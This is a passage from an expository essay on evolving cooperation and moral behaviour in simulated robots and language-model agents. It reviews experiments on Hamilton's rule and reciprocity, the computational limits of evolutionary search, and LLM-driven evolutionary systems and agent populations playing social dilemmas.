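A further run with unrelated robots separates cooperation from altruism. For the first 300 generations, each large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed it. Pushing large tokens benefited the robots that did it, and they collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then divided the same 10 points equally among the whole team. Within 200 generations the preference had reversed, and the team's total score had fallen significantly. The robots still pushed some large tokens, but apparently only because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart. Selection had made the average robot worse off, because a robot reproduces by scoring more than its competitors, even if everyone's score is falling.

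Floreano and Keller report a similar pattern in robots that could signal the location of food with a light. Signalling attracted competitors, which put the signaller at a disadvantage. Related robots evolved to signal anyway, but unrelated robots selected as individuals never evolved altruistic signalling.

### Testing the rule with numbers

The token experiment compared only clones and unrelated robots, so it could not show how much relatedness altruism requires. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, treats this experiment as a quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule, but that confirmation came from a later experiment with a different task.

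In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used groups of eight robots and eight food items, each of which one robot could push alone. A third output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item. A robot that kept it received *c* points. A robot that shared it received nothing, and the other seven split *b* points equally. The researchers could therefore set the cost and benefit of altruism exactly, which is almost impossible with animals.

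The researchers set relatedness by choosing how many clones to put in each group. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1, and eight unrelated robots gave 0. Seven copies of one genome and one of another gave about 0.75, the average chance that a robot's groupmate is its clone. Groups with three genomes gave about 0.54 when split 6:1:1 and about 0.25 when split 3:3:2.

Suppose keeping an item earns 1 point, and sharing it gives the others 4 points in total. In groups with a relatedness of one half, about 2 of those points go to the sharer's clones on average. This is more than the 1 point the sharer gave up, so genomes that share leave more copies. At a relatedness of one quarter, about 1 point goes to clones, so sharing and keeping do equally well.

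The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The experiment was possible only in simulation, because testing one population in a single real arena would have taken almost two years.

At the start, the robots shared about half of the food they collected. Where relatedness was lower than *c*/*b*, sharing fell nearly to zero, and where it was higher, sharing rose nearly to 100%. Mutation kept it from reaching either limit. Where relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, average sharing did not differ significantly from the initial half, but individual populations drifted far apart. A standardised measure of the variation between them was 0.204, compared with 0.018 and 0.015 on either side of the threshold. Hamilton's rule predicts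 this drift, because at the threshold selection neither favours nor opposes sharing and only chance changes it.

The rule predicted the switch correctly every time, even though several assumptions that biologists often make when they apply it did not hold for the robots. One is that mutations have small effects. In samples from two of the 25 combinations, a single moderate mutation changed foraging performance by more than a quarter in 40% to 44% of robots. The effect of a mutation also depended on the robot's other genes in nearly 60% of cases.

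The experiment was less demanding in another respect, because sharing an item always lost the sharer the same amount and gave the others the same amount, however generous the others were. Van Veelen identifies this condition, equal gains from switching, as the case in which Hamilton's rule is safe. The results therefore show that the rule holds with complicated genetics, but not that it would hold in a game like Axelrod's, where the value of helping depends on what the other player does.

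### What the experimenters supplied

This result supports the second premise, that simulated populations can reproduce the evolution of human social behaviour. A robot's fitness depended only on the points it received, and it received none for an item it shared. Altruism evolved anyway, under the same condition that biologists use to explain it in organisms from bacteria to social insects.

The experimenters decided which robots met. In every generation they broke up the old groups, cloned the selected genomes and put the copies together in fixed proportions. When they grouped the robots at random instead, altruism almost disappeared, even when sharing gave the others a hundred times what the sharer gave up. The unrelated robots did not evolve reciprocity either, and could not have, since their controllers had no memory of past encounters.

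The experimenters also decided who competed with whom. Robots helped only members of their own group but competed for places in the next generation with the entire population. If each group had instead filled its own eight places, a group of generous clones would have left as many offspring as a group of selfish clones, and sharing would have had no advantage. Something similar happens in nature when offspring stay close to their parents. Neighbours are then related, which favours helping, but they also compete for the same places, which works against it. In simple models the two effects cancel out. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* mentions this cancellation, which theorists described in 1992, in its published reply to the reviewer.

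In the sharing experiment, the designers gave every robot an output for altruism, so evolution only had to find the right setting. Winfield argues that evolutionary robotics generally models artificial selection, and calls it "robot husbandry". Researchers design the first generation by hand and breed from it for a few hundred generations at most, so the final robots are never very different from the first. His example is a swimming robot that could evolve a better backbone but could not have evolved one in the first place.

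The altruism that evolved was also much simpler than human morality. The robots could not recognise their clones, so they shared with whoever was in the group. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, the outsider received as much from each shared item as anyone else, while clones in other groups received nothing. People keep track of who deserves help, and often help those who are not related to them. Nowak thinks that indirect reciprocity led to the evolution of morality and social norms, and that it depends on remembering reputations and using language to spread them, neither of which the robots could do. These experiments reproduce one of the processes that probably shaped human morality, but leave out those that extend it beyond the family.

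### Choosing the population structure

This may not be a problem for engineers, because a programmer can easily fill a team with identical agents, whereas animals cannot choose how related their neighbours are. Hamilton's rule then favours altruism whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. In the token experiment, Waibel and colleagues recommended teams of clones as the safe choice when designers can't tell how much cooperation a task will need, provided the task doesn't call for specialists. Floreano and Keller report that the same general method has produced controllers for a swarm of small flying robots that spread out to form a radio network for rescue workers.

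With clones, a population of 100 teams contains only 100 different genomes instead of 1,000, so the search may settle too early on a poor solution. When the arena contained only small tokens, which required no cooperation, unrelated robots selected as individuals did best. This was apparently because they had more genomes, since their advantage disappeared once the researchers equalised the number. Waibel and colleagues suggest using more teams to make up for the lack of variety.

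If the aim is to build a useful machine, it doesn't matter if the population structure needed for costly help to survive is rare in nature. But choosing the structure also means choosing whom the agents will help. With clones, it made no significant difference whether the researchers selected individuals or whole teams, because everything one robot gained or gave away counted towards the same genome. Grouping clones together was therefore another way to make the algorithm maximise the team's total score.

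That total includes nobody outside the team. A person shares no genes with a robot controller, so *r* is zero, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect the controller to give up even a little fitness to benefit a person. An engineer who wants agents that help people would have to include people's gains in the agents' fitness, and decide which gains to count and how to measure them.

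## Why evolution and learning are slow even in fast simulations

The experiments so far support the second premise, at least for simple kinds of cooperation. Wallach's first doubt was about the third premise, that a simulation can run fast enough to be useful.

Evolution and learning can be slow for three reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others. A search may need a huge number of generations before a good strategy appears. Each candidate may take so long to test that even a search of only a few generations is slow. And some feedback comes from people or later events outside the computer, so running the simulation faster doesn't make it arrive sooner.

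### The size of the search

One run of Axelrod's genetic algorithm tried at most 1,000 of about 10²¹ possible strategies. A computer checking 100 strategies a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4% of them (Axelrod put it at less than one percent). Even at a billion a second, checking them all would take about 37,000 years.

The genetic algorithm found strategies as good as tit for tat without anything like an exhaustive search. A run lasted 50 generations of about 24,000 moves each, or about 1.2 million moves in total, which a modern computer can play in seconds. The third premise is therefore true for a problem of this size.

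The amount of computation rises quickly with population size when agents play one another instead of a few fixed opponents. A population of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. With Axelrod's matches of 151 moves, the larger population would need about 75 million moves per generation.

Nowak avoided this by letting each agent pick one random partner, so a population of 1,000 needs only about 1,000 games a generation. Agents' scores depend more on luck this way, but raising the number of partners from 1 to 100 made no discernible difference to the results. Playing fewer games allowed runs of a million time steps and populations of up to 100,000. In an earlier study of the same kind, everyone played everyone, which limited the populations to 100 or 200 agents. These were too small to show the reliable cooperation that Nowak reports, which appears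 only with about 1,000 agents or more.

### Dead ends and early commitments

Fast simulations don't help if the population has no route to a better strategy. Most of Axelrod's populations stopped at reciprocity, a local maximum, although populations in a quarter of the runs evolved strategies that scored higher.

Early changes also constrained later evolution. The six letters for the imaginary rounds before a match determined which of the other letters governed the opening moves. Different runs settled on different imaginary histories, usually within the first few generations. The history was arbitrary, but once it was fixed in a population, the rest of the string adapted to it. A later mutation in one of those six letters would make the player open with letters that had not been selected for opening play.

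Stricter selection does not solve the problem of slow evolution. If nearly all offspring come from the very best individuals, the next generation scores higher, but the population loses the variety it needs for later improvements. Axelrod describes this as a trade-off between exploiting what already works and exploring what might work better.

### Moving targets

When opponents evolve too, a strategy that does badly in one generation can do well in another. In the ten-round matches of the running example, selection removes tit for tat when fewer than one in nine agents play it and spreads it when more do. A programmer therefore can't assume that the best strategy saved from one generation will still be the best later.

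Populations can also lose behaviour they have evolved, as they did in Nowak's cycles of cooperation and defection. When cooperation was costly and the mutation rate was below 0.01%, even populations of 1,000 spent more time defecting than cooperating, so running the simulation longer would mostly have produced more cycles.

### Good variants that die out

A better strategy usually starts as a single copy, which can easily disappear. Suppose ordinary agents leave one offspring on average, a new variant leaves 1.1, and the numbers vary at random. The variant leaves no offspring in a third of cases, and its line eventually dies out in about 82% of cases. The same improvement may have to arise five or six times before it spreads.

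A larger population produces the same variant more often, although it doesn't protect a single copy from being lost. It also reduces the role of luck in which of two established strategies takes over. Among 20 agents, an advantage much smaller than 5% makes little difference to the outcome. Smaller populations therefore need less computation per generation but more generations.

### Traits that need two changes at once

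The wait becomes much longer when an improvement needs two changes and the first is harmful by itself. Biologists call this a fitness valley. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives the example of two touching parts of a protein, where changing either part alone does damage but changing both together does not.

In a large population, the second change usually happens while carriers of the first are still rare. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* calculates how often this succeeds. The average waiting time, in generations, is

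*T* = 1 / (*N* × *u* × *p*)

where *N* is the population size, *u* is the chance that an offspring has the first change, and *p* is the chance that its line goes on to produce a successful carrier of both.

Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and each change occurs in 1 in 10,000 births. If carriers of the first change leave 10% fewer offspring than other agents, a line of carriers has about ten members on average before it dies out. Each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of also getting the second change, and suppose a carrier of both has a one in five chance of founding a lasting line. Then *p* is 10 × 1/10,000 × 1/5, or 1 in 5,000, and the average wait is 50,000 generations. An improvement that needed only one change would take 50 generations on average.

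In Axelrod's experiment, any string that scored one standard deviation below the average had no offspring. If an improvement required two letters to change, and the first change alone lowered the score that far, both changes had to occur in the same birth. Each letter had about a 1 in 140 chance of mutating. In a population of 20, a given letter therefore changed in at least one string about once every 7 generations, but a given pair changed together only about once every 980 generations, and a run lasted just 50 generations.

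### Robots that never evolved reciprocity

Real behaviour may need far more than two changes. André and Nolfi (2016) tested this with simulated robots in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. They wanted to know why animals seldom reciprocate, even though game theory predicts that reciprocity should be widespread.

Two robots foraged together in an arena one metre square and earned a point for every food item they drove over. Sometimes a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. A stuck robot took 2,000 time steps on average to free itself, but only 400 if its partner came close and stayed there. A partner that helped lost time it could have spent collecting food. A neural network with 182 connections controlled each robot, and evolution adjusted their strengths.

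In the first phase, the robots had no memory. André and Nolfi evolved populations of 100 robots for 500 generations, ten times with unrelated partners and ten times with each robot paired with its own clone. As Hamilton's rule predicts, clones evolved to stop foraging and free their stuck partners, while unrelated robots became good foragers and rarely helped. At the end of the runs, the best unrelated robots had a helping rate of 0.006 when they could see their partner and 0.042 when they couldn't. For clones, the rates were 0.151 and 0.039. The unrelated robots avoided stuck robots because a collision could leave them unable to pull away, so they helped less than they would have by accident.

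The researchers then gave unrelated robots a memory, an extra input showing how often the partner had helped when the robot was stuck. This meant a robot could have evolved to help only helpful partners. After 2,000 generations in each of ten runs, the robots still hardly helped, and the memory had no effect on how much they did.

Reciprocity might have failed to evolve because the network was too simple for it, or because it did not increase fitness in this environment. To test the first explanation, André and Nolfi bred robots under a different rule, which added fitness for helping when the memory input was high and subtracted it for helping when the input was low. After 1,500 generations they had an efficient reciprocator, so the network was capable of reciprocity. To test the second, they also bred a robot that always helped and one that almost never did, and measured the payoffs for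 every pairing.

| | Selfish partner | Helper partner | Reciprocator partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| **Helper** | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| **Reciprocator** | 147 | 203 | 173 |

Selfish robots and helpers are in a prisoner's dilemma. When reciprocators are rare, they do worse than selfish robots, but they do better once they exceed about 27% of the population. When the researchers added one reciprocator per generation by hand, reciprocity survived in all 15 simulations, so it was advantageous even though evolution had not produced it without help.

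The reason was the number of changes needed. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating robots to be as similar as possible to the selfish one, but they still differed from it in 25 connections on average, and the closest differed in 15. By contrast, in the five-letter code from the first section, changing only two letters turns constant defection into the grim trigger. At the mutation rate in this experiment, if fifteen connections each needed one particular bit to flip in a single birth, the chance would be 1 in 10³⁰. This estimate is crude because other combinations would also work, but no realistic number of generations would be enough at such low odds.

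A complex ability can normally evolve in stages because each small improvement helps a little, but here the early stages of reciprocity put robots at a disadvantage. A few robots in the evolved populations helped selectively, but some of them watched their partner so closely that they neglected to forage, and others collided with it and got stuck. An imperfect reciprocator can make up for these losses only if others already reciprocate, so selection removed these robots before their behaviour could improve.

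Two attempts to make the transition easier also failed. Populations that started with unconditional helpers stopped helping before they could evolve to help selectively. Reciprocity didn't appear either when robots were paired with clones half the time for 1,000 generations, and then with unrelated partners for another 1,000.

The experiment used one kind of robot doing one task, and André and Nolfi point out that reciprocity has evolved in some animals. They suggest it may start where a little cooperation already benefits the helper and becomes more valuable when others join in, but they did not test that. Still, the result should worry anyone hoping to evolve moral behaviour without specifying it. Keeping a promise or accepting an apology probably takes at least as much machinery as freeing a stuck robot, and having only half of that machinery may be useless. The robots evolved reciprocity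 only when the researchers rewarded it directly, which required knowing what behaviour to reward.

The experiment also shows how long evaluation can take. Each robot had five trials of 20,000 steps, each representing a tenth of a second. In a real arena, this would take nearly three hours per robot and about 16 years for one run of 500 generations. Simulation made the study possible, but a builder whose test needs real robots or real surroundings can't rely on it.

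### Learning within one lifetime

Reinforcement learning gives an agent feedback after every move, while evolution gives it one score at the end of its life. Learning can still be slow, because the benefit of good conduct often comes later and the agent has to connect it with the right action. A simple learner updates the value of a move from the reward that follows and its estimate of what comes next. If the important consequence is ten moves away, the agent must go through the same sequence about ten times before its estimate for the first move changes. Other methods pass the reward back along the whole sequence at once, but then every move in between gets some of the credit, even if it didn't help.

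How much a learner values later rewards also affects what it can learn. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when cooperation is stable between two learners who remember the previous round. Their model multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, a number below 1, for each round of delay.

With the payoffs of the running example, defecting against a grim trigger gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor is above one half. Defecting against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 point now and loses 1 in the next round only, after which both players cooperate again. Because a point next round is always worth less than a point now, two learners can never settle on win-stay, lose-shift with these payoffs. Learners also have to try moves at random to find out what works, and under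 the grim trigger a single experimental defection ends cooperation.

Each learner, like an evolving population, also faces a moving target. While one agent is estimating the value of cooperating, its partner is changing, so the estimate is soon out of date. Altmann, Phan and colleagues observe in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) that agents that adapt independently often end up defecting against each other unless something changes their rewards or incentives.

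Results from evolution may not carry over to learning. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) put 400 learners on a grid, where each played its four neighbours for 200,000 time steps in total. In evolutionary models, a network like this can sustain cooperation because cooperators form clusters. But the learners cooperated less than 25% of the time, even in games where a cooperator lost nothing by meeting a defector.

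In one of the games, a cooperator gave up 0.1 points and its neighbour gained 1.1. The gain was 11 times the loss, well above the factor of 4 that Nowak's network rule requires when everyone has four neighbours, but the learners' rate of cooperation was zero. A likely reason is that the rule describes agents who copy successful neighbours, which lets a thriving cluster of cooperators expand. These learners adjusted only to their own payoffs, and defecting earned more whatever the neighbours did. Ren and colleagues brought cooperation to nearly 100% by having agents learn to rate their neighbours and making each agent's reward depend on its ratings.

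Some learners do come to cooperate, as in simulations by Geng and colleagues, where pairs that began as constant defectors moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation was more attractive in that game because the benefit was five times the cost and the discount factor was 0.999. Random variation in the agents' experience also helped them escape from defection, much as chance helps a small population leave a local maximum. But a builder may not be able to provide such favourable conditions if the agents are to work in the real world.

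### Limits that faster machines do not remove

Theoretical computer science gives a more general reason to doubt that fast simulation is enough. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows exponentially with its size. A faster machine completes each step sooner but does not reduce the number of steps.

*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) applies this idea to evolution, using a standard model in which the effect of each gene depends on a few others. Even when it depends on only two others, in some cases every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. A population that starts there can keep improving for an astronomical time without reaching a local maximum.

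The same paper shows that no evolutionary process could reach a local maximum quickly in all such cases unless a large class of search problems is easy to solve. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) notes that most researchers think this unlikely.

These results concern the worst case. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) lists maintained cooperation among the traits that might involve such a hard search, but leaves it to future evidence how common hard searches are in nature. The 2013 theorem also assumes that fitness stays fixed, whereas in social games an agent's fitness depends on what the others do. So the results show that evolution isn't guaranteed to be fast, but they don't show that evolving moral agents must be slow.

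Complexity is a problem for top-down approaches too. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined the problems an agent must solve to follow major moral theories, such as choosing the plan with the best consequences, and found most of them intractable. The paper uses a salad bar to explain why. If ingredients can taste better or worse in combination, finding the best salad means checking every combination. Thirty ingredients allow about a billion salads. At a billion salads a second, checking every combination of 50 ingredients takes 13 days, and 60 ingredients take about 37 years (the paper mistakenly says 37 billion years). A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ingredients in the same time.

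Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that builders will have to accept conduct that is good enough. Using evolution to supply quick moral instincts, so that the agent can avoid the calculation, resembles some proposals about human decision-making. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines those proposals and finds that they only move the difficult computation from the agent to evolution. If choosing well is intractable for the agent, finding shortcuts that reliably choose well is intractable for evolution. This argument does not rule out an agent, evolved or programmed, that is merely good enough.

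### What parallel hardware can speed up

The most direct way to speed up evolution is to use more computers. Matches within a generation are independent, so a thousand processors can run a thousand at once. This largely solves the problem of slow evaluation for anything that runs inside a computer. Generations must still run in sequence, because each is bred from the scores of the last.

Extra machines can also run many separate searches, which helps when each has a reasonable chance of success. Eleven of Axelrod's 40 runs found the better strategy. At that rate, there is a 96% chance that at least one of ten runs will find it, and running all ten in parallel takes no longer than running one.

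Running many separate searches hardly helps when each has a tiny chance of success. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function. If selection doesn't guide the search, mutation tends to carry a nearly correct sequence away from the target, because a random change is more likely to spoil a correct letter than to fix a wrong one. The search time then usually grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They proved that adding more searches that start far from the target doesn't solve this unless the number of searches also grows exponentially. Recombining the sequences of two parents doesn't solve it either.

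They found that evolution can reach a target quickly if something keeps producing new starting points only a few mutations away from it. Most searches still drift away, but one soon succeeds. In nature, gene duplication may supply these starting points. A programmer can supply them by starting from strategies that already work, as André and Nolfi did when they added reciprocators by hand, but must already know roughly what a good strategy looks like.

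### Letting a language model propose the changes

Language models can supply some of that knowledge. In ordinary evolutionary search, mutation changes letters blindly, but in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model rewrites programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The system then picks programs from its database, has the model modify them, scores the results and keeps the best for further rounds.

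Having a model that understands code edit the agents is the strongest reply to the problem that evolution needs many generations. Such a model can make fifteen coordinated changes in one edit, without the harmful stages in between. It can also write tit for tat at the first attempt, because it has read about it. But this gives up the distinctive feature of the evolutionary proposal, which was that agents would develop their conduct without human examples.

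Later systems extend the method. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) divides the search into "islands" that run in parallel. A language-model agent runs each island, can do experiments before submitting a program, and periodically receives the best programs from neighbouring islands. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve with the model Gemini 3.5 Flash to evolve players for 50 games, including poker and games of coordination. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a model to make small, medium or large changes on request, which made the search more efficient in 252 runs with a fixed budget.

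However, using a language model to mutate programs can narrow the search. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models mutate short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. Each run was a neutral control, with no selection, so it showed the effect of mutation alone. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Blind mutation showed no comparable narrowing. Selection and deliberate efforts to preserve variety can counteract this, but a search that relies on one model may keep returning to familiar solutions, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to discover moral behaviour that people haven't already described.

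Using a language model to propose candidates doesn't reduce the computing needed to evaluate each one. Each proposal also takes far more computing than a simple mutation, such as changing one letter, so the method saves computing only if it needs far fewer candidates. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that such systems sometimes clearly beat simpler ways of using a language model, but that the gains depend heavily on the task, the starting program, the evaluator and the model.

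### Feedback at the speed of the world

All these systems need an evaluator that returns a score quickly, and games provide one. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) scores its programs by exploitability, which measures how much an ideal opponent could gain against them. In small and medium-sized games, a computer can calculate this exactly.

Writing the evaluator can be slow even in mathematics, where it is usually clear what counts as a correct answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. They spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The search was fast, but the experts had to look at the results, realise they had asked for the wrong thing, and try again.

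People may have to score moral behaviour themselves. If judging one agent takes a minute, judging the 1,000 candidates in one of Axelrod's runs would take about 17 hours, and judging the 50,000 robots in one 500-generation run by André and Nolfi would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. More judges would shorten this, but faster processors would not. The judges may also change their standards during a run, which Altmann and colleagues warn can disrupt training.

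Long-term consequences slow evolution even more, because neither more computers nor more people can shorten the wait. If it takes a year to see whether an agent's advice was good for someone, each generation takes at least a year, and 50 generations take at least 50. A builder can avoid the wait by using a model to predict the outcome, but the agents then evolve to do well by the model's predictions, and checking those predictions still takes a year.

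## What evolves in populations of language-model agents

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a language model edits the programs that evolve. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models as the evolving agents. Each agent is a language model with its own text, usually a prompt or a written strategy, which later generations inherit. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, whereas fine-tuning a model on moral rewards would change them.

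Language-model agents can already reason about promises, reputations and fair shares, so they don't have to build reciprocity from random parts, as André and Nolfi's robots did. Cooperation can therefore appear within a few generations. The agents can also read the rules, and the prompt often specifies what counts as success.

### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents each started with 10 units and wrote a strategy for a donor game. In each of twelve rounds, the program paired them at random, and one member of each pair, the donor, could give up some of its units. The recipient got twice that amount, as with cooperation in the running example. No two agents met twice, so nobody could return a favour directly. But donors could see how the recipient had recently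 treated others, which made indirect reciprocity possible.

After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment lasted ten generations, so one run produced only 66 strategies, compared with up to 1,000 in one of Axelrod's runs.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish others, only Claude's scores rose further. Claude's strategies also became more complex over the generations, and some took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. GPT-4o populations became less trusting. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

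### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer world

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated conditions closer to those in which human morality evolved. Their agents, which ran on GPT-5-mini, lived in a text-based hunter-gatherer world and died when they ran out of health points or reached a maximum age. Gathering plants was safe but yielded little. Killing an animal yielded about 13 points, but doing so reliably in one round usually took around four hunters, and a hunter lost 4 points in a failed attempt. Whoever struck the last blow got all the meat and chose whether to share it. Agents could also talk, give points away, rob and fight. Having a child used up 10 points, and the child started with only 3, so it usually needed help to survive.

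The prompt gave each agent one of four moral types:

- Selfish agents cared only about staying alive and having many children, and did nothing to raise them.
- Kin-focused agents cared for their relatives and would rob or kill anyone else to help them.
- Reciprocal agents helped those who would help them back.
- Universal agents cared about everyone, including agents who had hurt them, and refused to rob or fight.

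Each run began with eight founders, two of each type, and lasted 80 steps. Children inherited their parent's type without mutation, so selection could change how common the four types were but could not produce a new one.

In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, and agents talked for two rounds before each round of hunting and gathering and could see each other's types. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which each type had at least one living member at the end. Several types could survive in the same run.

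| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Only one round of talking | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, that universal and reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes, and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness in every setting. The survival totals fit these conclusions fairly well. Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4.

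The individual settings fit it less well. In the baseline, reciprocal agents survived in only 2 of 8 runs, the same as selfish ones, while kin-focused agents survived in 6. The kin-focused agents benefited from the universal agents' help and spent the surplus on their own families. The baseline is the only setting that the researchers repeated with other models, and the kin-focused type also dominated in 7 of 8 runs with Qwen-3.5 and 5 of 8 with Kimi-K2.5. In two of the other settings, selfish agents survived once and kin-focused agents never did. According to the paper's discussion, universal agents lead when talk is limited, but in the table reciprocal agents are ahead by 3 to 2. With four runs per setting, a difference of one run means very little.

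Most strikingly, when the agents' types were hidden, universal agents survived in all four runs and selfish agents in none. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook helpful agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them, whereas universal agents helped everybody and so quickly gained a good reputation. This is plausible, and no one could have got the idea from a table of fixed strategies and payoffs.

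The researchers acknowledge that the agents' individual behaviour came from their instructions, and that only the success of each type was an outcome of the simulation. GPT-5 correctly guessed agents' types from their actions 89% of the time, so the agents mostly followed their prompts. The instructions also made each agent answer questions in a memory form at every step, about whether the winner of a hunt had shared fairly, whether the winner was a free rider, and how to retaliate. Agents that punished unfair sharing were therefore partly responding to the researchers' questions.

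### Strategies written in advance

Other experiments use the language model only at the start. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and then simulated how populations of these three types of strategy would evolve. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

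Each model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude under each of three prompts. It then turned the strategies into programs, which played 1,000-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. One prompt described the game openly, one disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt.

Each population had twelve agents, each with an attitude and a new random strategy of that kind for every match. The populations evolved by a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, with better odds for higher scores, and replaces a randomly chosen agent with the copy. Without mutation, one attitude eventually takes over. If scores had no effect, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so the results can be compared with chance. Each condition was run 500 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the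 aggressive attitude took over, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

| Starting population | Chance alone | No mistakes | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Selection clearly worked against aggression when players made no mistakes, but the results were close to chance when they did. This is consistent with the results of the noisy tournaments described earlier.

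Zúñiga Bolívar reports that in balanced populations without mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. This count is fragile because neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open description of the game, for example, each took over in 49% of runs. The finding that aggressive strategies did poorly is more solid.

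The models also differed. With mistakes and an aggressive majority, aggression took over in up to 77% of Gemini 2.5 Flash runs. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. A company's ranking can therefore change between model generations.

### Larger groups and larger populations

In a two-player game, a player can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, which is harder in a group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and a collective or selfish attitude. The models had already written 512 strategies for each attitude and game.

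The assistants played in random groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. Each user then compared payoffs with a random other user and, if that user had earned more, tended to copy their model and attitude. Occasional mutations changed a user's model or attitude. Each combination of game and group size had 100 runs of 2,000 generations.

In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest from a shared stock that collapses if too many take a lot. Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

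| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Mutation changed attitudes equally often in both directions, so without selection about half of the users would have been collective. In groups of 64, selection removed most of the collective users and welfare collapsed.

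The public goods game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64, and so loses almost twice as much in the larger group. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, and its members do well enough for others to copy them. The chance of an all-collective group of 64 is about 1 in 18 quintillion.

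Population size has a different effect from group size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept groups at six players in another collective-risk game. Each player had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, or 20 per player, everyone lost their remaining units with a fixed probability. Players who each contribute 20 units keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, players keep more than that on average when the probability of loss is below one half, and less when it is above.

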